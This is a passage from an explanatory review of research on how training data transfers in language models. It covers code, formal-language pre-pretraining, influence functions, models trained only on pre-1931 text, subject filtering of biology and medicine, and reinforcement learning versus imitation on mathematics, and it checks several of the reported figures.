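With more code, however, the models were less accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones, understanding what an indirect answer implies, finding the meaning that related words share, answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has, and reasoning about fantastical situations. The reduction in text cannot fully explain this, because these scores also fell when the team added code and kept all the text.

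When code replaced text, its average effect across all the multiple-choice tasks was not statistically significant. Code increased the spread of results, with clear gains on the tasks that benefited most, whereas formal discipline predicts a general improvement. The gains were largest in formulas and sums, which have the most in common with code. Similarly, in trials of programming lessons for people, skills close to programming improved more than literacy did.

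### Which properties of code matter

Code has many features that might help models reason, including its layout, its strict order of steps and the English in its names and comments. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, altered these features one at a time. They started with 120,000 programming tasks and solutions in ten programming languages. In some versions they removed all the spaces, replaced variable names with labels such as var_4, swapped keywords for nonsense words, or moved comments to the wrong lines. They also had a language model rewrite the programs as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), as flowcharts, as numbered steps in English, or in an invented programming language. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these versions, in 3,331 experiments.

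Changes to structure and layout generally hurt performance more than changes to names and comments, especially in mathematics and programming. Pseudocode and flowcharts were an exception, since they discard the original layout but often worked as well as real code on everything except writing programs. Numbered English steps generally did worst, while misleading or absurd comments did surprisingly little harm. Models seem to benefit from an explicit pattern of steps, branches and repetitions, which they can learn even from code that can't run.

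The same study gives weaker evidence that code improves ordinary reasoning. For each task, the researchers compared an unaltered model with three copies fine-tuned on code, on natural language, and on an equal mixture of the two. One of the two copies trained on code came first in 64 per cent of natural-language tasks, compared with the 50 per cent expected if all four models were equally good. The figure for mathematics and code understanding was more convincing, at 86 per cent. The models had probably already been trained on plenty of code in pretraining, so the results may not apply to a model that had not.

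### What a model learns from brackets

Even heavily altered code has some meaning. To test whether structure alone can transfer, researchers briefly train a model on meaningless data before ordinary pretraining. They call this stage pre-pretraining.

The standard example is a formal language of balanced brackets. It has three types, ( ), [ ] and { }, which must close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, so ([{}]) is valid and ([{]}) is not. Suppose a model has received ([{} and has to predict the next symbol. The curly pair is complete, but the round and square brackets are still open, and the square one must close first. The next symbol can therefore be ] or any opening bracket, but not ) or }.

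To match brackets correctly every time, the model has to keep an ordered list of the open brackets, adding to the end when one opens and removing the last item when one closes. Counting the open brackets would be enough if there were only one type, but with several types the model has to find the most recent unmatched bracket, which may be a hundred symbols back, and ignore everything that has opened and closed since. English has similar dependencies. In "the keys that the man with the dogs lost are here", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", whatever comes between them.

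In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models of 160 million parameters on several formal languages before training them on about 665 million tokens of web text. Training on balanced brackets helped, but training on brackets that could cross, as in ([{])}, helped more. Every bracket in the crossing language still needs a partner, but the model can track them by keeping a separate count for each type. The researchers had expected the crossing language to help more because theory suggests that a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) can learn to count in a way that also works on longer strings.

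Their controls show that not all extra training helps. Random strings left the models worse at predicting text than no extra stage at all, and repeated strings did not help. An extra stage of ordinary web text helped less than brackets did. Too much bracket training was harmful, though, and for crossing brackets the smallest amount tested, about 30 million tokens, worked best.

The team also measured how much text the brackets could replace. A model of one billion parameters, with a budget of about 1.6 billion tokens, needed 33 per cent less training in total, including the training on brackets, to match the result of training on text alone. The models also became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These are improvements in language, and the team did not test reasoning.

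### Procedures, cellular automata and proofs

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple algorithms as well as brackets. The models had to sort random lists of symbols, reverse them, remove repeated items, or merge two lists without duplicates. For a 124-million-parameter model, about two million tokens of this material were enough to improve on standard pretraining. This amount was equal to 0.3 per cent of the web text, 0.2 per cent of the code or 0.1 per cent of the mathematics that followed. In the replacement experiments, models that started with lists matched the baseline using 55 per cent of the web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics.

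These comparisons mostly use perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the lists lowered perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3. Gains on tests of knowledge and common sense were smaller. One score rose from 37.3 to 38.2 per cent, and another, on a test where guessing gives 25 per cent, rose from 27.6 to 28.3.

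*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used more varied data. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to the state of their neighbours. The grids were 12 by 12, with ten possible states per cell, and a small, randomly generated neural network set the rule for each sequence. Because every sequence follows a different rule, a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

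The team trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these grids before ordinary pretraining. For comparison, some models had no extra stage, and others trained first on the same number of tokens of brackets or ordinary text. The models trained on grids had the lowest perplexity, usually 4 to 6 per cent below that of models with no extra stage. They even did better than models first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much.

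Reasoning improved less consistently. The share of school mathematics problems that models with 1.6 billion parameters solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. Performance on programming problems showed no statistically significant gain. The largest improvement was on BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of tasks, where the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent.

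Proofs are closer to what most people mean by formal training in reasoning. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, wrote a program that generates proofs from 247 patterns of inference. In one pattern, "Q or P" follows from "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". They trained a 254-million-parameter model to predict the next step of these proofs, using 2.5 billion tokens, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

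On 17 elementary tasks, including word forms, string manipulation and simple reading comprehension, this model averaged 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 for a model with no extra stage. A model that started with an equal amount of brackets averaged 80.3, and one that started with an equal amount of list procedures like those of Jiang and colleagues averaged 76.8.

A ten-point lead after so much text is impressive, but the team could afford only one full training run for each model, so part of the lead may be luck. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with an extra stage reached 80 per cent, which favours the extra stages because it excludes any task that only the plain model learned. Perplexity improved by less than 1 per cent. The lead is in elementary language skills, and the team did not test harder reasoning, so it is unclear whether training on proofs would help a model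 evaluate an argument.

### Different procedures improve different skills

If abstract exercises strengthened a general faculty, a good exercise should help with most tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained very small models on one procedure and then on one task, testing many combinations. In the recall task, the model receives 30 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one symbol. In reversed addition, the digits run backwards, so carrying goes in the same direction as reading. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

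| Training before the task | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Multiplication | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 59 | 76 | 43 | 83 |
| Balanced brackets, 4 types | 98 | 53 | 36 | 47 | 56 |
| Balanced brackets, 16 types | 97 | 88 | 84 | 39 | 96 |
| Merging lists | 10 | 49 | 51 | 64 | 17 |
| Cellular automaton | 11 | 70 | 91 | not tested | 77 |

Training on four types of bracket nearly perfected recall but made reversed addition much worse. Training on merging lists helped with multiplication but ruined sorting. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, because repeated runs of the untrained model on reversed addition varied by more than 20 points, but the changes in recall and the fall in sorting are too large to be chance. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the training sequences, so they depended on the order of the symbols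 rather than on which symbols appeared.

This is evidence against a single general faculty and fits the theory of identical elements quite well. A model that has learned to close nested brackets can already find a matching item far back in a sequence, which is what the recall task requires. Crossing brackets require only counting, and pretraining on four types of them left recall at 7 per cent. However, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a shorter forerunner of the same work, lists this difference as unexplained. The best evidence for a more general benefit comes from the 16-type brackets, which gave higher averages on four of the five tasks.

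### Where in the model the benefit lies

A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Jiang and colleagues tested which kind of layer accounts for the benefit of training on a procedure. After training a model on one, they kept what one kind of layer had learned and reset the rest of the model to random values before the next stage of training.

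A model that had first learned to copy its input scored 19 per cent on recall when the researchers kept all its layers, and 99 per cent when they kept only the attention layers. What the other layers had learned interfered with recall. The researchers also combined attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates with feed-forward layers from a model trained on a cellular automaton. The combination averaged 89 per cent on four tasks, compared with 81 per cent for those attention layers alone and 57 per cent for a model with no earlier training. A model can therefore have at least some of these skills without the others.

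With real data, the layers that carry the benefit depend on the subject. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers carried most of it for plain code and feed-forward layers for web text, while commented code and worded mathematics needed both. The web text result is odd because researchers generally think feed-forward layers store facts, and lists of random symbols contain none. Lee and colleagues, who used cellular automata, instead found that attention layers produced most of the gains and that feed-forward layers helped only when the automata suited the target subject.

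The earlier training might also help only by putting the model's weights (another word for parameters) in a better range of sizes, which almost any training might do. Neural networks learn better when their starting weights are of suitable sizes. To test this explanation, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. On the small test tasks, shuffling removed nearly all of the benefit, except in sorting, where part of it remained. Adding random noise to the weights also eroded the benefit. Another test examined whether the procedures simply taught attention layers to concentrate on a few positions. Forcing an untrained model to do this did not reproduce the gain in recall.

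Shinnick and colleagues also shuffled the weights of a model that then learned ordinary language, and part of the benefit remained. Weight size therefore does not explain the gains in recall and arithmetic, but it may explain some of the improvement in predicting text. This matters because the experiments with larger models rely mainly on measures of text prediction.

### Early or late in training

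Formal material might do more for a model that has not yet learned much else. Ma and colleagues tested this by also adding code later, when they fine-tuned the small text-only model to follow instructions. Compared with instructions that contained no code, the mixed set raised the law score from 25.2 to 26.1 per cent and the logic score by what may again be one question. It lowered science from 44.5 to 43.4 per cent and analogies from 30.5 to 28.7. Both programming tests improved. The team concluded that code should go into pretraining if the aim is general reasoning. But the pretraining data contained 50 gigabytes of code and the later stage only 150,000 examples, so the two stages differed in the amount of code as well as the timing.

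Some developers already include worked reasoning before post-training, as the Olmo 3 team did in midtraining. *Logic Before Language* began training with proofs, a symbolic form of worked reasoning, and their effect was still measurable after about 100 billion tokens of text. When the researchers removed 40 per cent of the weights, the model that had started with proofs lost 14 per cent of its score on the elementary tasks, while the one without them lost 25 per cent.

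Cheng and colleagues did not train another model on the text first and the same proofs afterwards, so their experiment does not show that the advantage came from placing the proofs early. A fair test would give identical models the same worked examples at different points in training and keep the total fixed. It would also need to continue through post-training, because a model that started without worked reasoning might catch up once it practises on thousands of mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the advantage survives fine-tuning.

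### Whether the benefit lasts in larger models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 3 billion parameters, and the gains do not change consistently with size. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the reduction in perplexity from list procedures grew from 3 to 5 per cent on web text but shrank from 7 to 3 per cent on code. Lee and colleagues found that the gain from cellular automata rose from 4 to 6 per cent on educational web text between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. On a different collection of web text, it fell from 8.6 per cent at 400 million parameters to 5.8 per cent at 3 billion.

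The amount of ordinary training also matters because an early advantage can fade as a model trains on more text. The next table compares results on web text.

| Data placed first | Parameters | Tokens of text afterwards | Tokens per parameter | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lists | 350 million | 1.6 billion | about 5 | 3% |
| Merged lists | 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion | about 5 | 5% |
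| Cellular automata | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | about 20 | 4% |
| Cellular automata | 3 billion | 98 billion | about 33 | 6% |
| Proofs | 254 million | about 100 billion | about 400 | 1% |

The model trained on by far the most text for its size gained the least. This might mean that the benefit eventually fades, but the proofs were also a different kind of data from the rest, and Lee and colleagues saw no decline in their 3-billion-parameter model over 98 billion tokens. On the elementary tasks, the proofs also still gave a large lead when the difference in perplexity had nearly disappeared.

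Large models train on far more text than most of the models in these experiments did. The larger Olmo 3 model had well over a hundred tokens per parameter, and its data already included a great deal of code and mathematics, which may teach the same operations as training on brackets and lists. An extra stage of abstract data could then be redundant, or it could still help if learning those operations first makes later material easier to learn. To settle this, a developer would have to train two models of that size, one with the extra stage and one without, and compare them on reasoning tasks as well as perplexity.

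## Tracing and removing training data

Pretraining experiments show how a chosen type of data affects a small model. Most of a large model's training text is not chosen in this way, and researchers have two main ways to study its effects. They can estimate which documents influenced a given answer, or they can train a model without some of the documents and test what it can no longer do.

### How an influence function works

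The direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer is to delete the document, retrain the model from scratch, and see how much the probability of the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take millions of training runs. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. It gives the rate at which the answer's probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training.

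Researchers start by working out which change in the model's parameters would most quickly make the document more probable. They then correct this change for the rest of the training data. Some parameters cannot move far without making the model worse at predicting everything else, so extra weight on one document would shift them only a little. The last step is to calculate how much the corrected change raises the probability of the answer. In symbols:

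influence = aᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d lists how much the document's log-probability changes with each parameter, and a is the same list for the answer. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the overall training error curves as the parameters change.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with d = (2, 1) and a = (1, 3). If the error curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, H⁻¹ might divide the first number in d by four and leave the second alone. The corrected change is then (0.5, 1), and the influence is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.5. A negative result would mean that giving the document more weight makes the answer less likely.

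For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. The usual approximation, called EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as independent. It covers only the feed-forward layers and estimates the curvature of each from much smaller tables of averages.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked whether these estimates correspond to real effects. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks, removed documents according to their influence scores, and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning data, although the same check on pretraining data would take far more compute.

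### Documents that contain answers and documents that contain methods

Ruis and colleagues then applied the method to the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions of types it usually answered correctly. The smaller model's reasoning questions included arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger model's included simple equations. Both models also had to calculate the slope of a line through two points.

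For 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents. The figure was 30 per cent for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. On the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

For the sums, the main explanation is not that the answers were missing from the sample, because a search of part of it found worked steps for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the top 500. For the slopes and equations, the search found only three such steps. Those answers might have been missing from the sample, so their absence is weaker evidence.

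Documents that gave the method for finding a slope, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), as a formula or a few lines of code ranked highly for the slope questions. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced one question also tended to influence others of the same type. Most factual questions did not share influential documents this way, nor did most control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

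These results suggest that the models learned methods that work for any numbers, from documents that explain or apply those methods. A model that answered from memory would depend on documents containing the answer. If the models had instead developed one general faculty of reasoning, the documents that helped with slopes should also have helped with sums or equations, but influence scores for different types of reasoning were mostly uncorrelated. This is near transfer, in which the identical elements are the methods that problems share.

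Code may be an exception, because it was prominent for every type of reasoning question. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as its share of the training data would predict. Other sources of code supplied about twice their share. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the right working less likely, so the result does not show that more code is always better. Experiments that added code to pretraining also found mixed effects.

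The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was only a small part of the pretraining data. If the models relied on rare documents that the sample missed, the documents with methods would only be the most influential of those sampled. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers. It is harder to explain why influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. A model that reasons from a broad range of documents should show the opposite, though this result may be noise.

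The approximation also leaves out attention layers, which accounted for much of the benefit of abstract procedures in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The study did not trace the fine-tuning data. Its questions were all elementary mathematics, so it can't show whether a method learned from mathematics helps with law. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier tracing work, on models of up to 50 billion parameters, in which larger models relied on documents more abstractly related to the answer. If that trend continues, the strongest systems may transfer methods more broadly than the two models in this study did.

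### Models trained only on old text

Leaving out everything written after a certain date removes whole subjects at once, including computing. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. For comparison, the team trained a model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913.

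Keeping later text out is difficult. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books, and editors add introductions. Levine and colleagues used an automatic filter to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but Talkie-1930 can still give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in TypewriterLM, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a volume in a series that began before 1914. The archive had dated the volume by the year the series started.

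Luo and colleagues looked for leaks more systematically by measuring how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025 were under each model. For the historical models, events became increasingly improbable from around the cut-off date, while for a modern model the measure stayed roughly flat. They also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. No historical model managed this for more than 0.1 per cent of events after its cut-off.

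A low figure can also mean that a model recalls few facts of any kind. The best version of TypewriterLM gave a correct explanation and year for only 6.2 per cent of the events before its cut-off. Talkie-1930's chat version scored 34.5 per cent, so its near-total failure on later events is better evidence that the filtering worked. But these tests would probably not detect a stray page of computer code.

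### Missing subjects and poorer text

Talkie-1930 scored lower than its twin on average. When Levine and colleagues excluded questions that would make no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved, so subjects missing from its training data probably account for about half of the gap. The two models scored about the same on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Poor transcription may explain much of what remains. Software had converted the printed pages to text, often with many errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same old texts. Models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from the machine transcriptions as from the human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. An old-text model may therefore do badly on a reasoning test because of transcription errors, so its result would not show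 that reasoning depends on modern subjects.

The style of the test questions also matters. Luo and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They removed examples that required knowledge from after 1800, then had a modern model rewrite some of the remaining ones in older prose. The table gives accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score about 25.

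| Model | Latest training text | Original test | Later topics removed | Rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 7 billion parameters | 1913 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie-1930, 13 billion | 1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 2019 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 billion | 2025 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing later topics changed little, but changing the style then cut Talkie-1930's deficit against Qwen3-4B from 15 points to less than 2. Talkie-1930 is about three times larger, so the two models do not learn equally well. Still, a model does not seem to need training on modern subjects to predict what is likely to happen next in a kitchen or on a farm.

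*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of Levine's twins reverses on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. On questions of knowledge and inference, some from old textbooks, Talkie-1930 gave the highest probability to the right answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for its web-trained twin. Some of the wrong answers were in a modern style, so part of this advantage may come from recognising period prose. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not match commercial systems.

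TypewriterLM is weak at harder reasoning. On the more difficult part of ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 27.9 per cent and GPT-2 XL scored 28.2. Most of the questions have four options, so both models did little better than guessing, although Luo and colleagues take the near-tie as a sign of real reasoning ability in TypewriterLM. Talkie-1930 scored 35.6 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored 51.6.

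### Learning to program from text written before computers

Programming is a useful test of far transfer for these models, because a model trained on text that ends in 1930 should have had no practice in it. Levine and colleagues put a few short Python programs in the prompt as examples, asked for a new one, and gave each model 100 attempts per problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, although they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie-1930 wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model may have grasped inverse functions, but one changed character is slight evidence for that.

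More training on code greatly narrows the gap. A developer who publishes as ricdomolm fine-tuned Talkie-1930 and its web-trained twin on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. According to the *talkie-1930-coder* model card, Talkie-1930 then solved 4.5 per cent of 446 software repair tasks (about 20), and the web-trained model solved 5.8 per cent (about 26). If these unreviewed figures are right, training on web text, including its code and writing about computing, led to only about six more repairs.

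Old books may teach enough about language and procedure to make programming learnable later. Alternatively, the fine-tuning may account for nearly all of both models' performance. Testing a third model trained only on the fine-tuning data would help separate these explanations. Both scores are also so low that a larger difference might appear in models able to attempt the harder repairs.

Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether such a model could arrive at inventions made after its cut-off, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have measured only the probability the model assigns to short descriptions of later events. This probability falls for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The test measures how unfamiliar the later world is to the model, and a model could score well on it without being able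 to invent anything.

### Filtering out a subject

Filtering by subject leaves the style and quality of the remaining text largely unchanged, so it gives a cleaner test of what one domain contributes. Safety researchers have used it to keep hazardous biology out of models that anyone can download. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, between 8 and 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models repeated a small part of their data to match the unfiltered model's token count.

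The team used multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats to measure what the models had lost. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter version, where the models rated each answer separately and could not compare them, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on 53 subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

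General ability therefore did not make up for the missing material. Further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text largely failed to restore the knowledge, and training on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect. But when the knowledge was learned in ordinary pretraining and suppressed afterward, the same Wikipedia training quickly brought it back, which suggests that suppression had only hidden it.

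A larger model with better general skills might work out more of what was removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and passages within them. Fragments matter because models can learn from them, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

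The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The largest model trained without medical passages predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Measuring prediction of medical text makes filtering look more effective, since the filter acts directly on that skill, but the largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not noticeably fall.

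Within this range, gains in general ability did not make up for the missing medical text. However, these models were small, and below 1.8 billion parameters even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the examination questions to be informative. The experiment mainly shows that medical knowledge does not transfer from other subjects. It is weaker evidence about medical reasoning, because models this small have little of it to lose.

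No filter can separate subjects perfectly, because they share content. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which uses a model trained on Wikipedia, a weak filter removes only the biology articles and leaves any biology in articles on related subjects. A strict filter also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and with them useful knowledge of those subjects. The paper instead confines the unwanted subject to certain parameters during training and then erases those parameters. This removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss on other subjects.

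### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model that has never learned a subject may still be able to use information about it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to find a fact in a technical passage and apply it to a question. The models must have learned that ability from other subjects.

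This is real transfer, but the task was easy. The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them without difficulty with the abstract in front of them. Practical scientific work also requires judging which of several sources to trust, or working out why a procedure failed, which the test did not cover. Results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model are also a poor guide to what a much larger model could do with a whole textbook in its prompt.

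## Post-training on mathematics alone

Filtering shows what a model lacks when a subject is missing from pretraining, but developers more often want to know how extra training in one subject affects a model already trained on a wide range of text. Mathematics is a common choice because its answers are easy to check. Two studies from 2025 tested whether improvement in mathematics transfers to other domains. One concluded that it does if the model is trained with reinforcement learning, and the other concluded that it mostly does not.

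### The same problems taught by imitation and by reward

Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model with no post-training, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two copies by SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with the right final answer. One of these copies learned from solutions in which Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, and the other from its more direct answers. The third copy learned by RLVR, making 16 attempts at each problem.

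The team then gave the models 12 tests in three groups. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Group | Test | Base model | SFT, long thinking | SFT, direct answers | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (competition) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 (competition) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
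| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
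| Non-reasoning | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RLVR copy improved on every test. The copy that imitated long thinking nearly matched it on three of the four mathematics tests and in science, but got worse at programming, health-care questions and all the non-reasoning tests. Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning lets gains in mathematics spread to other skills, while imitation often makes a model lose them.

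The study reports an average of 60.0 for the RLVR copy on the other reasoning tests, but the four scores average 51.0. The 60.0 is probably a misprint, because the reported lead over imitation, 5.1 points, is close to the 5.7 points that the correct average gives.

### Calculating the Transferability Index

The Transferability Index compares a model's gains elsewhere with its gains in mathematics:

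Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics)

On AIME 2024, for example, the RLVR copy rose from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain of 42.7 ÷ 13.0 = 3.28. Its relative gains on the other mathematics tests were 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, so the average across all four is 1.76. On the other reasoning tests, the gains were 0.35 in science, 0.37 in programming, 5.11 in planning and 0.07 in health care, which average 1.48. The index is therefore 100 × 1.48 ÷ 1.76, or about 84.

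The study reports 79.6. For the copy that imitated long thinking, it reports 68.6, but the scores give 85.7. That copy also scored 68.6 in planning, so someone may have copied the wrong number. When calculated from the scores, the index for other reasoning is slightly higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning, the opposite of the study's conclusion.

Planning accounts for nearly all of both values. The base model's 10.7 per cent on these multiple-choice questions is below chance, which again suggests a problem with answer format. After training, all three copies scored between 65 and 70, although they had learned in different ways and one had barely improved on AIME. Most likely, each had learned to finish with a readable answer. The next table leaves planning out.

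| Training | Index with all four tests | Index without planning | Average change without planning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 84 | 15 | +9.5 |
| SFT, long thinking | 86 | −1 | +0.9 |
| SFT, direct answers | 742 | −25 | −0.9 |

The value of 742 shows another weakness of the index. This copy improved little in mathematics, so the formula divides by a small number and makes that poor result look like excellent transfer.

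The contrast between the two methods is clearer when planning is excluded than it is in the printed indices. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised science scores by 15 points and programming scores by 11. Imitation of long thinking raised science scores by almost as much but lowered programming scores by 8. The science questions cover physics, chemistry and biology, so some of the science gain may come from calculations and count as near transfer.

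### Lost skills and unreadable answers

On the non-reasoning tests, the imitating copies seem to have forgotten a great deal. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts, and random answers should be right about half the time. One copy scored 2.3 per cent, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer.

Huan and colleagues' own results support this. They also tested Qwen3-14B, the version of the model that its developer had fully post-trained. When thinking was switched on, its score fell from 70.7 to 5.5 per cent on HaluEval, from 90.5 to 42.9 on following instructions and from 44.1 to 2.6 on questions about a passage. These lower scores are very close to those of the copy that imitated long thinking. The same parameters produced both sets of scores, so the model still had the skills when it scored badly.

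Some of the loss may still be real. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B still scored 66.1 per cent on common sense about time, while the copy trained by imitation scored 38.2. The copy that imitated direct answers also did badly on HaluEval and on following instructions, so long thinking cannot be the whole explanation. That copy may have treated every request as a mathematics problem.

Both kinds of failure matter to users, but a developer can restore a lost answer format with a few examples or a change of settings, whereas restoring lost knowledge takes more training. The RLVR copy's gains need the same scrutiny. Its index of 29 on the non-reasoning tests falls to about 5 without CoQA, on which the base model scored only 10 per cent.

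### The audit of other models

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 open reasoning models, most of them trained by other teams. Their main comparison lists nine models trained by SFT and six trained by reinforcement learning. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models have a negative index, and five of the six reinforcement learning models have a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, the two groups' indices overlap, and eight of the nine SFT models have a positive index.

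The five positive values are less impressive than they look. The highest, 104.5, is for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent on one test and from 1.1 to 2.1 on another. Its scores fell on the other two tests, and its average over all four fell slightly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has an index of 76.1, although its average did not change. The printed index for a third model, General-Reasoner, is 38.9, but calculating it from the model's scores gives about −6.

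All six reinforcement-learning models also started from raw base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that could already follow instructions. OpenThinker2-7B, for example, is an SFT model whose HaluEval score fell to 0.1 per cent from the 64.6 per cent scored by its starting model. The raw model of the same size scored only 17.2 per cent, so the score of a model trained from it could have fallen by at most 17.2 points.

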